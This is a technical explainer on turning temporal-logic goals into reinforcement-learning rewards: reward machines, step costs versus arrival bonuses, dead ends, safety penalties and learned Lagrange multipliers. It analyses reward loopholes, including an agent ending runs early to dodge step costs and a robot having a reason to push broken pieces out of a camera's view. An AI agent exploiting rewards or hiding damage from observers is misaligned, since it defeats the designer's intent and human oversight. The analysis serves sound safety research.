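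A simple reward machine that passes on its own passes in every environment. Any loop in the product returns to the same machine state and environment state, so it follows a loop in the machine and has the same sum. A machine that fails on its own may still pass in a particular environment. If the coffee pot holds a single cup and nobody refills it, the total reward from the refill machine can never exceed 1. With five cups, the total can reach 5. Neither limit holds if somebody refills the pot.

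Random transitions complicate the search because the agent may be unable to stay on a loop that exists in the product. If every trip over the wet floor might end in the stairwell, the robot can't be certain of repeating the trip forever, and these random exits can keep the expected total reward finite. The relevant structure is an end component, a set of states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and get from any state to any other. Under any policy, an infinite run eventually stays inside an end component with probability 1.

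Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*, classify end components by what happens to the running total:

- In a *pumping* component, some policy drives the total to infinity with probability 1. This is possible exactly when the highest expected long-run average is positive.
- In a *zero* component, every loop sums to zero and the total stays bounded.
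- In a *gambling* component, the highest expected average is 0, but some policy makes the total swing beyond every positive and every negative limit.

A fair coin toss that pays 1 or −1 each time produces a gambling component. The average reward is 0, but an agent that can leave at any time can keep playing until it is 100 ahead and then stop. It reaches 100, or any other target, with probability 1. Baier and colleagues give a similar example and note that no policy with finite memory can do this, because the agent has to keep track of an unlimited total. A designer who checks only averages in the product would miss the problem.

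The algorithm for finding components where the total reward can rise without limit first computes the highest average reward per step and a policy that attains it. The total can rise without limit if this average is positive, but not if it is negative. If the average is 0, the algorithm checks the loops in the part of the component where the policy ends up. If some loops have nonzero sums, that part is gambling, and the total can rise without limit. If all the loops sum to zero, the algorithm replaces them with direct moves to a single state, which preserves the totals, and repeats the process on the smaller model. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model.

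### What existing tools can test

QuAK, the Quantitative Automata Kit, comes close to automating the loop search for the machine alone. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (*QuAK*, 2024) built it to analyse properties such as a device's power consumption, using automata with a number on each transition. A deterministic reward machine has this form once its terminal states have transitions back to themselves with reward 0. QuAK computes the highest long-run average reward with a standard algorithm that finds the loop with the largest mean, and computes the lowest by reversing the signs of the rewards first. Both results are 0 exactly when the rewards on every reachable loop sum to zero.

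For the one-cup machine, both are 0. For the refill machine, the highest is ½, because "coffee" and "office" can alternate over unrestricted traces. The version that Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2025) present in *Automating the Analysis of Quantitative Automata with QuAK* can also return a trace that attains the value, made up of an opening part and a part that repeats forever. For a faulty machine, the repeating part shows which loop lets the reward grow without limit.

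*Extending QuAK with Nested Quantitative Automata* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and colleagues, 2026) covers sums over finite stretches of a run. A parent automaton starts child automata, each of which adds up numbers until it stops. In the paper's example, a child starts at each request to a server and adds 1 per step until the server responds, and the parent averages the results. A single response can take arbitrarily long, so these sums have no fixed limit, unlike the long-run average of an ordinary automaton. For one type of nested automaton, QuAK first tests whether the children's sums can grow without bound. As in the earlier looping argument, it looks for a child whose sum is so large that the whole system must have repeated a configuration with a higher sum the second time.

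*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for comparing ways of turning temporal goals into rewards. The tool tests whether an agent trained on the rewards learns to pursue the goal. The user supplies a finite model of the environment, a goal written as an LTL formula or an automaton, and a reward scheme, which can be built in or new. Mungojerrie trains a policy on the rewards, and its model checker then calculates the probability that this policy meets the goal. It can also calculate the highest probability any policy could achieve. In one example, a gambler with 5 units makes fair bets to try to reach 7, and must stop if the fortune falls to 1 unit more than once. The learned policy succeeds with probability 5/7, which is the highest possible.

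Mungojerrie allows a discount factor of 1 only if the run is certain to end in a state that gives no reward, so no positive loop can repeat forever. Its tests apply to one finite model at a time, and a poor result can also mean that training ended too early. But the tests can reveal faults that no loop search would find. For example, although the one-cup machine passes the zero-loop test, the model checker, given a model of the office with the wet floor, would show that a robot trained with γ = 0.9 delivers the coffee less reliably than it could.

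## Paying for "eventually": once on arrival, at every step afterwards, or a cost until then

The automaton for an eventuality F p has two states. It starts in "waiting", moves to "done" at the first step where p holds, and stays there. Designers use three encodings, which differ in the rewards they assign to each step spent waiting, the step of arrival, and each step after it.

| Encoding | Each step spent waiting | Step of arrival | Each later step |
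|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated payment | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Step cost | −1 | 0 | 0 |

This machine has only two loops, one that stays at "waiting" and one that stays at "done", so the loop check is quick. A single reward on arrival makes both loops worth 0, and the total never exceeds 1. A reward at every step after arrival makes the loop at "done" worth 1, so the total has no upper limit. A penalty at every step until arrival makes the loop at "waiting" worth −1, so the total has no lower limit.

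### What each encoding adds up to

Let T be the first step at which p holds, with T = ∞ and γᵀ = 0 if p never holds. On a run that never ends, the returns are as follows.

| Encoding | Total | Discounted sum | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment | 1 if p ever holds, otherwise 0 | γᵀ | 0 |
| Repeated payment | infinite if p ever holds, otherwise 0 | γᵀ/(1 − γ) | 1 if p ever holds, otherwise 0 |
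| Step cost | −T | −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) | 0 if p ever holds, otherwise −1 |

If the agent receives a reward of 1 only when it first reaches the goal, its expected total reward is exactly the probability of success. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define that probability as a sum over steps: the chance of arriving at step 1, plus the chance of first arriving at step 2, and so on. Each term is the expected reward at that step. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses the same encoding with the sign reversed, because planners usually minimise costs. Entering the goal costs −1 and every other step costs 0.

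The expected total of the repeated reward is infinite for any policy with some chance of arriving, so a robot that delivers the coffee one time in a hundred ties with a robot that always delivers it. The long-run average distinguishes between them. After n steps, a run that arrived at step T has an average of (n − T)/n, which approaches 1 as n grows, however late the arrival was. A run that never arrives averages 0. The expected long-run average is therefore the probability of success. Alur and colleagues use a machine of this kind to prove that an optimality-preserving translation of eventualities into long-run averages exists.

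The expected total step cost is minus the expected arrival time, or minus infinity if there is any chance of never arriving.

All three encodings give the same optimal policies when rewards are discounted, there are no other rewards and runs never end. The step cost is the repeated payment minus 1 at every step. On a run that never ends, this subtraction lowers every policy's average by 1 and every policy's discounted sum by 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same under either measure. The discounted sum of the single payment is 1 − γ times that of the repeated payment, so these two encodings also rank policies the same way when rewards are discounted.

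Runs do end, though, and one that stops early avoids some of the per-step penalties and misses some of the repeated rewards. With the repeated reward, an agent that has arrived loses 1 for every step it is switched off, while with the single reward it loses nothing.

### Where the repeated payment comes from

The convention of checking a formula at every step and giving a reward whenever it is true is older than reward machines. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) made the reward in a state depend on whether the history up to that state satisfies a formula, an approach they had introduced the year before. They wrote the formulas in a past-tense version of LTL. In one example, the agent receives a reward for achieving a condition immediately after a command to achieve it.

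The past-tense formula "a delivery has happened" produces a repeated reward, as F delivered does in a compiled reward machine. To reward only the first delivery, the designer has to write a different formula.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) lists both formulas among those from the original work and gives equivalents in its own future-tense language, where the symbol $ means "the reward is received now". *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) expresses the same pair in LDLf, a logic for finite traces that includes regular expressions.

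| Language | Reward the first delivery only | Reward the delivery and every later step |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense LTL | delivered ∧ ¬Y O delivered | O delivered |
| LTL with $ | ¬delivered W (delivered ∧ $) | G (delivered → G $) |
| LDLf | ⟨(¬delivered)∗; delivered⟩ end | ⟨true∗; delivered; true∗⟩ end |

O stands for "at some point so far" and Y for "at the previous step". W is a weak "until", which doesn't require its right-hand side to ever come true. The star in the last row means "any number of steps like this". The first LDLf formula describes any number of steps without a delivery, then a delivery, then the end of the trace. The second allows anything before and after the delivery.

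In the $ language, the planner rewrites the formula after every step to describe the rewards still to be given. Before the delivery, ¬delivered W (delivered ∧ $) stays the same. When the coffee arrives, the formula would be false without a reward, so the planner gives one. The formula then becomes "true", which requires no further rewards. After the same step, the other formula becomes G $, which requires a reward at every step from then on.

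Thiébaux and colleagues deliberately left "eventually" out of this language because the formulas only have to determine when the agent receives a reward. A designer who starts from `F delivered` ("eventually delivered") therefore has to decide whether it means one reward or repeated rewards.

Brafman and colleagues also offer a way to keep the simpler formula and still give the reward only once. They add a "stop" action that makes a new fact, "done", true and allows no further actions. Every reward formula φ becomes done ∧ φ. The robot then receives the reward for the formula F delivered at most once, when it stops, and receives nothing if it never stops. This also changes what an agent should do when it has several goals, because it gets no reward for a formula that was true earlier but is false when it stops.

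Repeating the reward did little harm in this older work, partly because Bacchus and colleagues and Thiébaux and colleagues require a discount factor below 1, which keeps the sum finite. Brafman and colleagues allow γ = 1, and a reward repeated on an endless run then has no finite value. These researchers also wanted to let a designer specify how much different histories are worth, rather than to reproduce a probability of success. A designer may well value every hour in which a building has working heating.

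Even with discounting, the choice matters when there is more than one goal. One of Thiébaux and colleagues' examples gives a reward of 5.2 the first time p holds and 7.3 at every step from the first time q holds. If both become true at the start, p is worth 5.2 whatever the discount factor, but the rewards for q add up to 73 with a factor of 0.9 and 730 with a factor of 0.99. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes q ten times as important relative to p, even though the reward values are the same.

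A coffee robot may need to be rewarded more than once, but not at every step. Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has requested it and the robot has not yet served it. Thiébaux and colleagues have a formula for this pattern, which rewards only the first achievement after each command. The total reward can then grow with the number of requests, but the robot can't increase it by delivering extra cups unless it can prompt more requests.

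The convention carried over to reward machines. Camacho and colleagues take their definition of when to give a formula's reward from Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), so their coffee formula needs the extra clause. In 2026, Olivieri and colleagues still describe the reward at each step as the result of evaluating the formula at that step.

### A slow certainty against a quick gamble

Suppose policy A always reaches the goal at step 20. Policy B reaches it at step 2 half the time; otherwise the run ends at that step in failure. For F p, A has value 1 and B has value ½, so A is better. If a run earns 0 after it ends, the policies compare as follows under each encoding.

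| Encoding and return | A | B | A wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single payment, total | 1 | ½ | always |
| Single payment, discounted | γ²⁰ | ½γ² | γ > 0.962 |
| Repeated payment, long-run average | 1 | ½ | always |
| Repeated payment, total over N ≥ 20 steps | N − 20 | ½(N − 2) | N > 38 |
| Step cost, total | −20 | −2 | never |
| Step cost plus a bonus R for success, total | R − 20 | ½R − 2 | R > 36 |

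With plain step costs, B scores much higher. Half of its runs fail, but failure ends the step costs just as success does. A policy that always failed at step 1 would score even higher, with a total of −1.

A large enough bonus for success fixes this. A gains ½R more than B from the bonus but incurs 18 more in step costs, so A has the higher total reward when R > 36. If R is below 4, even B's step costs exceed what it gains from the bonus, and an agent that can end the run immediately will do so.

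The same calculation works for any two policies. If A succeeds with probability p_A after an average of t_A steps, and B succeeds less often, with probability p_B after an average of t_B steps, then A wins when

R > (t_A − t_B)/(p_A − p_B).

The difference between the probabilities can be arbitrarily small. If B succeeded 99.9% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed 18,000. The designer doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance, and no fixed bonus is large enough for every environment, so the step cost with a bonus is not optimality-preserving.

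Discounting the single reward has the same weakness. A scores higher than B if γ¹⁸ > ½, so the threshold for γ is about 0.962. If B succeeded 99.9% of the time, γ would have to exceed 0.99994 for A to score higher. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward machine avoids the problem in general.

The row for a fixed number of steps matters because training runs usually have a time limit. If the designer stops every run after 30 steps and rewards the agent for each step from arrival onwards, A collects 10 and B collects 14 on average. The long-run average of these rewards would favour A, but the agent only experiences runs of 30 steps.

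The result for step costs also depends on what happens after a failure. If B's failures leave the robot stuck in a stairwell and the step costs continue forever, B's expected total is minus infinity, and A scores higher without any bonus. B still succeeds as often as before, so its value under F p is unchanged.

### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal, such as a stairwell with no way out. Dead ends cause trouble for the stochastic shortest path problem, a standard planning model in which an agent has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. The usual definition requires that some policy reach the goal with probability 1 from every state, and that a policy have infinite cost from any state where it may fail to reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues point out that the first condition rules out many real tasks, including one with a robot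 in a building with staircases.

If the robot can avoid the dead ends from its starting point, step costs still work. Every policy that risks the stairwell has an infinite expected cost, so any policy that is certain to arrive in finite expected time is better. But value iteration, the basic algorithm for these tasks, never finishes, because it updates the estimated cost of every state until the estimates converge, and the estimates for dead ends grow forever. Kolobov and colleagues show that search algorithms that start from the initial state can handle this. As the estimated cost of a dead end rises, the search drops policies that lead there.

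If every policy risks a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost. A robot that fails one time in a thousand then has the same expected cost as a robot that always fails. Kolobov and colleagues propose two remedies.

**A finite penalty for failure.** The obvious version charges a penalty D on reaching a dead end and stops the run. This can make a state that might still reach the goal look worse than a dead end. Suppose D = 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01 and leads to the goal with probability 0.01 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, slightly more than the dead end's 100. Raising D doesn't help if the action's cost rises with it, as in their general example.

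They therefore let the agent give up in any state at a cost of D. This is equivalent to adding an action that costs D and leads straight to the goal, so the problem becomes an ordinary shortest path problem. The lowest expected cost from any state is then at most D. Nobody has to tell the agent which states are dead ends, which is useful because a reward rule based on labels can't detect the stairwell but can easily assign a cost to a "give up" action.

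If the agent can give up, A costs 20 and B costs 2 + ½D. The agent gives up at the start if D is below 4, chooses B if D is between 4 and 36, and chooses A if D is above 36. The threshold of 36 is the same as for the success bonus because, when every run ends in success or failure, a bonus of R for success and a penalty of R for failure differ only by a constant.

Some failures can't sensibly be assigned a cost. Kolobov and colleagues use the example of climbing Mount Everest, where every route carries a risk of death. They first find the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choose the one among these with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed. This rule never selects B, however slow A is, and every policy it selects is optimal for F p.

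The calculation has two stages. The first computes P\*(s), the highest possible probability of success from each state s. The second discards every action that lowers this probability, removes the dead ends and changes the probability of moving from s to s′ under an action a from T(s, a, s′) to

T(s, a, s′) · P\*(s′)/P\*(s).

The new numbers are the transition probabilities given that the run eventually succeeds. For example, if the best action leads to the goal with probability 0.8 and into the stairwell with probability 0.2, that action leads to the goal with probability 1 in the new model. The new model has no dead ends, so the usual algorithms apply. However, they need the transition probabilities, which a planner has but a learning agent must estimate.

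*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also counts the costs of failed runs, until the goal becomes unreachable. Suppose two policies each reach the goal in 2 steps half the time. In the other half, one fails at step 2 and the other wanders until it fails at step 100. Both cost 2 under Kolobov and colleagues' rule, but under the variant they cost 2 and 51. The difference matters if wandering uses up the robot's battery.

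Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a finite threshold for the penalty D above which the two remedies select the same policies. At or below the threshold, the agent may accept a much lower chance of success. In their example, one action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches it. With D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the one that always works.

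They know of no principled way to choose D but report that guessing is usually easy. They tested 21 problems from planning competitions, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. A penalty of 500 gave the right policy every time, and the search was at least ten times faster than the two-stage method. This is a good argument for the large penalty when the planner has a model, because the two-stage method is then available as a check, which it isn't for a designer setting rewards for an unknown building.

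A single reward on arrival needs no special treatment for dead ends. In the stairwell every reward is 0, so the expected total is 0. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* uses this to find the dead ends, which are the states from which the best policy's expected total is 0.

### The case for step costs

The obvious argument for step costs is that designers usually care how long a task takes, whereas F p holds however long p takes to become true. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two actions that can make p true, one with probability 0.1 on each try and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that keeps trying either action will eventually succeed, so both have value 1 for F p and both earn a total of 1 from a single reward on arrival. The first takes 10 tries on average and the second takes 2, so step costs give −10 and −2 and favour the second.

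Ignoring time also creates a problem for an agent that chooses its actions one at a time. Suppose the robot is in the safe corridor, from which it can reach the office with certainty. Stepping forward keeps its highest possible probability of success at 1, but so does standing still, because the robot can still deliver the coffee later. An agent that only looks for an action with the highest value may therefore stand still forever. A small cost per step makes moving forward better than standing still, and the second stage of Kolobov and colleagues' method does the same without reducing the chance of success.

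Step costs can also help during learning. If a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0, a single reward on arrival leaves them at 0 until the first success, so nothing guides the search. With step costs, every action the agent tries soon has a lower estimate than the ones it hasn't tried, which pushes it to explore.

The lack of early feedback is a serious obstacle on harder tasks. Olivieri and colleagues trained a simulated car on parking tasks with rewards that depend only on whether the formula is satisfied, and on the more complex tasks the standard algorithm never found a successful policy. They kept the rewards but added hypothetical experiences to the training data, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do, and replayed failed runs as if the car's final position had been the goal. On the hardest parking task, the car learned to succeed only when they used both techniques. A designer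 can therefore deal with rare rewards without adding a cost that changes the optimal policy.

If speed is part of the task, step costs have the advantage of fixing the trade-off between time and the probability of success. With a cost of 1 per step and a success bonus of R = 36, saving one step is worth 1/36 of a success, or about 2.8 percentage points of probability, whether it comes early or late in the run. The person choosing R therefore knows how much risk the robot should accept to save time. With discounting, the trade-off depends on when the delay occurs. At γ = 0.962, an 18-step delay lowers the value of a success from 0.93 to 0.46 if the success would have come at step 2, but only from 0.021 to 0.010 if it would have come at step 100.

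A deadline can express a preference for speed while keeping the reward between 0 and 1. Bacchus and colleagues mention a reward for delivering an item within five time steps of an order, and note that the best policy in bad weather may be not to attempt the delivery. With a deadline of 10 steps, A is worth 0 and B is worth ½, so the gamble is the right choice. With a deadline of 20 steps, A is worth 1 and the gamble is a mistake. The machine needs extra states to count the steps, and the designer has to choose the deadline.

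## Paying for "always": safe-step bonuses, violation penalties and how large a penalty must be

The automaton for an invariance G p also has two states. It starts in "intact" and moves permanently to "violated" at the first step where p fails. Designers again choose among three encodings. In the table, a safe step is one where p holds.

| Encoding | Safe step while intact | First violation | Later violating step | Later safe step |
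|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single penalty | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated penalty | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Safe-step bonus | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus stops at the first violation because the goal has failed by then, and a compiler that checks G p at every step produces this rule. Some designers keep giving the bonus on safe steps after a violation. This reward equals the repeated penalty plus 1 at every step, so on runs that never end it ranks policies the same way as the repeated penalty, whether rewards are discounted or averaged.

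The standard cart-pole task, which has no target regions, can be rewarded in more than one way. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes two. One gives a reward of 1 for every step without a fall, which makes the return infinite if the pole stays up forever. The other gives a discounted penalty of 1 at each fall, and the penalty can repeat because the pole is reset upright afterward. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a widely used software version, ends the run at the first fall. By default it gives 1 per step, and a time limit of 500 steps caps the total at 500. An optional setting gives −1 at the fall and 0 otherwise, so a fall at step 10 has the same total as a fall at step 400, while their default totals are very different.

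### Scoring three failed traces

The totals below are for three traces, with steps counted from 0. The first trace violates p once at step 10, the second once at step 1,000, and the third ten times in a row, from step 10 to step 19.

| Trace | Value under G p | Single penalty | Repeated penalty | Safe-step bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One violation, at step 10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| One violation, at step 1,000 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1,000 |
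| Ten violations, steps 10 to 19 | 0 | −1 | −10 | 10 |
| No violation | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

With the single penalty, the total reward is always the goal's value minus 1. The expected total is therefore 1 less than the probability of meeting the goal, so a policy maximises the expected total exactly when it maximises that probability.

The other two encodings rank the failures. The repeated penalty makes the third trace ten times as bad as the first, which can reverse the choice between policies. Suppose one policy always breaks one decoration, and another breaks nothing 95% of the time and 100 decorations otherwise. Their expected totals are −1 and −5, so the agent picks the policy that is certain to fail.

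The bonus makes the second trace a hundred times as good as the first. As with the repeated reward for F p, all policies with any chance of success have an infinite expected total, so they tie. If every policy must eventually fail, G p gives them all the value 0, while the bonus gives a higher total to those that fail later. A designer of a balancing robot may well prefer the bonus for that reason.

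With discounting, the single penalty also becomes smaller the later a violation occurs. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 0.90 at step 10 and 0.00004 at step 1,000. An agent would therefore accept a certain violation at step 1,000 to avoid a 1% risk of one at step 10, which carries an expected penalty of 0.009. For a first violation at step T, the discounted bonus is (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) and the discounted single penalty is −γᵀ, so the two encodings rank all policies in the same order.

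In the long-run average, both penalties go to zero, so only the bonus separates safe traces from unsafe ones. Alur and colleagues use the bonus to turn the probability of safety into an average reward. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues calculate that probability with linear programs in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* (2025).

### After the first violation

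Once the robot has broken one vase, the single penalty can't apply again, so the robot has no reason to go around the other nine if walking straight through them saves a step. The same is true with the safe-step bonus. Only the repeated penalty still gives the robot a reason to limit the damage.

The "violated" state now has a loop with a sum of −1, so the total reward has no lower limit, and the discounted sum can fall to −1/(1 − γ). A machine with k + 1 states can restore a limit by penalizing only the first k violations. In a building with ten vases, k = 10 covers every vase if the "broken" label is true only at the moment a vase breaks. If the label instead stays true while the pieces lie on the floor, one accident brings a penalty of 1 per step until somebody sweeps them up. The robot then has as much reason to push the pieces out of the camera's view as to sweep them up.

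*FAITH* (2026) measures violations by severity instead of number. A harm function assigns each state a number, which is positive if the state is unsafe and higher for worse states. The safety score of a run is the highest number it reaches, so if the harm function has an upper limit, the score does too. After an accident of severity 3, further accidents of severity 3 don't change the score, but one of severity 4 raises it. This suits a designer who cares about the worst moment, such as the hardest collision, but not one who cares about total damage, such as how many vases are broken.

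### A bounded return without an end

If the agent gets a single reward for F delivered, its return is fixed once the coffee arrives. By contrast, no finite trace can establish that G p is met, because p could still fail later. With a single penalty for violating G p, the return is always 0 or −1, but as long as p has held so far, the agent can still incur the penalty.

Suppose a vase stands on a wobbly shelf and falls with probability 0.001 at each step when the robot is not holding it. If the robot lets go for good, the vase will eventually fall with probability 1, so letting go lowers the expected total reward by 1. With γ = 0.99, letting go lowers the expected discounted reward by about 0.09, measured from the moment of release. Both figures are the same after a million steps of holding as at the start. The bounds on the return limit how much the agent can lose, but they don't limit how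 long it has a reason to keep holding the vase.

Whether the agent must keep acting depends on the environment and the labels. In the office example, decorations break only when the robot steps on them, so a parked robot satisfies G ¬broken forever. A pole on a cart, however, falls without constant correction. A small change to a label can turn the first kind of task into the second. If "broken" is true whenever any decoration in the building breaks, not only when the robot steps on one, the robot has a reason to protect the decorations from visitors for as long as it runs.

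### Adding a reward for useful work

Designers rarely want a robot that only parks, so they add a task reward, and the size of the penalty then matters. Suppose the robot receives 1 for each delivery, and going around a decoration in a narrow passage limits it to one delivery every 20 steps. If it knocks the decoration over, it receives a single penalty of 100 but can then make a delivery every 10 steps.

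Breaking the decoration raises the delivery reward by an average of 1/10 − 1/20 = 0.05 per step. After 2,000 steps, the careful robot has earned 100 from its deliveries, and the careless one has earned 200 but lost 100 to the penalty. They are tied at that point, and the careless robot is ahead from then on. With discounting, the extra deliveries are worth about 0.05/(1 − γ), which exceeds 100 when γ is above 0.9995.

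| Return | Penalty needed to make breaking unprofitable |
|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | more than 5 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.999 | more than 50 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9999 | more than 500 |
| Total over N steps | more than 0.05N |
| Total over an endless run | no finite penalty is enough |
| Long-run average | no finite penalty is enough |

A penalty of 1,000 only moves the break-even point to 20,000 steps, or to a γ of 0.99995. A task reward that accumulates for long enough outweighs any fixed penalty. Under the long-run average, no fixed penalty is large enough, because the faster deliveries raise the average from 0.05 to 0.1.

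Penalizing each new violation does not help here, because the robot needs to break the decoration only once. A penalty for every step after the breakage grows at the same rate as the benefit of the extra deliveries. If it is more than 0.05 per step, it outweighs that benefit over a run of any length, though the return then has no lower limit.

### When a finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a large enough penalty works under certain conditions. Their setting has a set of failure states that the agent should never enter. They call a state viable if some policy can avoid failure forever from there. A robot sliding towards a vase too fast to stop is in an unviable state, even though nothing has broken yet. The theorem assumes that

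- actions have no random effects;
- rewards have fixed limits and the return is a discounted sum;
- from an unviable state, failure follows within some fixed number of steps T;
- the run ends at failure, so the agent earns nothing afterwards.

The proof compares an action that leads to an unviable state with one that keeps the agent safe. Let R be the highest reward per step in unviable states, R₁ the highest reward for a step that leads to one, r₀ the lowest reward for a safe step, and V₀ the lowest return that the best safe policy has from any viable state. The unsafe action earns at most R₁ at once. After it, the agent can collect R for at most T + 1 steps, and the penalty p arrives at most T steps later, so its discounted size is at least pγᵀ. The safe action earns at least r₀ + γV₀. The unsafe action is therefore always worse if

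p > [R(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (R₁ − r₀)/γ − V₀] / γᵀ.

When the penalty exceeds this threshold, every policy that maximises the penalised return avoids failure from every viable state and earns as much as any safe policy can. Increasing the penalty further does not change either property.

The division by γᵀ makes the threshold very sensitive to the delay before failure. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and V₀ is 0, the formula gives these values:

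| | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 22.9 | about 2,150 |
| γ = 0.99 | 12.7 | 68 |

A short-sighted agent gives little weight to a penalty that arrives 50 steps later. Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. For the robot, that event would be the slide towards the vase rather than the crash.

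They also calculate penalties for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with γ = 0.6. If the satellite receives a reward only for resting at its target position, any positive penalty is enough. If it receives 1 per step near the target regardless of its speed, the penalty has to be 111, because it can also collect that reward while flying past on the way to a crash. A different reward, which subtracts for high speeds and thruster use, requires a penalty of 136, because staying safe then reduces the satellite's reward and makes failing relatively more attractive. With γ = 0.6, a nine-step delay alone multiplies the necessary penalty by about 100.

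The coffee robot violates the last of the four conditions because it keeps delivering after the breakage. Massiani and colleagues note that the theorem extends to such cases with a larger threshold, because discounting limits what the agent can still earn. That limit rises with γ, so both the theorem and the break-even calculation show that a finite penalty is enough for any given γ, but no single penalty is enough for all of them.

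Many current learning algorithms add a bonus for random behaviour to encourage exploration, which breaks another assumption. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that no finite penalty then reproduces the safe policy exactly, because the optimal policy gives every action some probability. If an action that must never happen has probability 0.000045 at each step, the agent has a 99% chance of taking it at least once in 100,000 steps. Larger penalties can bring the per-step probability as close to 0 as desired. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also the one the safe policy favours, so the designer can train with the bonus and then always run the most likely action. In their experiments, the bonus also kept the agent further from danger. On a grid with a cliff, a higher bonus moved the agent's path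 away from the edge and made it longer.

### Penalties under randomness

When outcomes are random, even the safest policy may have some probability of violating the goal. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that random disturbances generally make it impossible to guarantee safety unless, for example, they are bounded. The penalty must then be large enough that small differences in risk outweigh differences in task reward.

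For undiscounted tasks that end, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a penalty that makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of ending in an unsafe state. If task rewards lie between r_min and r_max, the reward for an unsafe ending should be just below

(r_min − r_max) · D/C,

or below r_min if that is lower. D is the longest expected time that any policy takes to end the run. C, which they call controllability, is the smallest difference between two policies' probabilities of ending safely, taking for each pair the state where they differ most. For the earlier choice between a 20-step certainty and a quick gamble that succeeds 99.9% of the time, the formula gives 20/0.001 = 20,000, close to the exact threshold of 18,000.

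This value is better read as a worst case over task rewards in the given range, although the theorem presents it as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. If reaching the safe goal gives a reward of 10 and every other step gives −1, the agent may well head for the goal even with no penalty, yet the formula gives a large one.

As with the success bonus for F p, no single penalty works for every building, and a designer who doesn't know the building can't calculate C. Nangue Tasse and colleagues let the agent estimate the penalty during training, as the gap between the lowest and the highest return it currently expects. They also tested different penalties in a grid with lava, where a quarter of the moves were random, by varying the reward for entering the lava from 0 to −5. Agents trained with small penalties fell in more often, and large penalties lengthened training, so a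 huge penalty can be a poor choice in practice even when it is harmless in theory.

### Constraints with learned multipliers

Instead of choosing a penalty, the designer can set a limit on violations and let the algorithm find the penalty. In a constrained MDP, every step has a reward and a separate cost, and the agent must

maximise the expected return from rewards, subject to: expected sum of costs ≤ d.

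The usual method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, where λ is a weight called a multiplier. While the agent learns from the adjusted reward, the algorithm raises λ if the average cost is above d and lowers it if the average cost is below d, but never lets λ fall below 0. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes this as a sequence of ordinary problems with adjusted rewards.

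For the coffee robot with γ = 0.9999, the multiplier λ must exceed 500. Suppose λ starts at 100, the limit d is 0, and λ rises by 10 after each round of training in which the robot breaks the decoration. After 41 such rounds, λ reaches 510 and breaking the decoration no longer increases the return. If the return is a total over training runs of N steps, λ must exceed 0.05N, so a value learned on short runs is too low for further training on longer ones. In an endless undiscounted run, λ would rise forever. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which learns a separate multiplier for each state of a self-driving car, uses this unlimited growth to identify states where the car can't meet the constraint. The best multiplier is infinite in those states, finite on the boundary, and 0 where the constraint has no effect. In practice, the method treats any value above a fixed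 threshold as infinite.

A single multiplier for all states is often enough. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that one number worked, growing during training until it enforced the constraint, although in theory the multiplier should depend on the state and action.

The limit d determines how close the constraint is to G p. Only d = 0 requires that p is never violated, and the method has the most trouble with this limit. The average cost can't be below 0, so every early violation raises the penalty λ and nothing later lowers it. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks for robots, earlier work had allowed a cost of 25. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered the limit to 0, training with multipliers became unstable and the agents no longer earned a reasonable reward.

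Even with a looser limit, the multiplier lags behind the policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the current value of λ may produce an unsafe policy at any point in training, although the final policy is safe. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) attribute violations during training to a multiplier that overshoots and oscillates. The ordinary rule adjusts the multiplier using only the accumulated excess cost. Their method also uses the current excess and its trend, as in thermostats and cruise controls.

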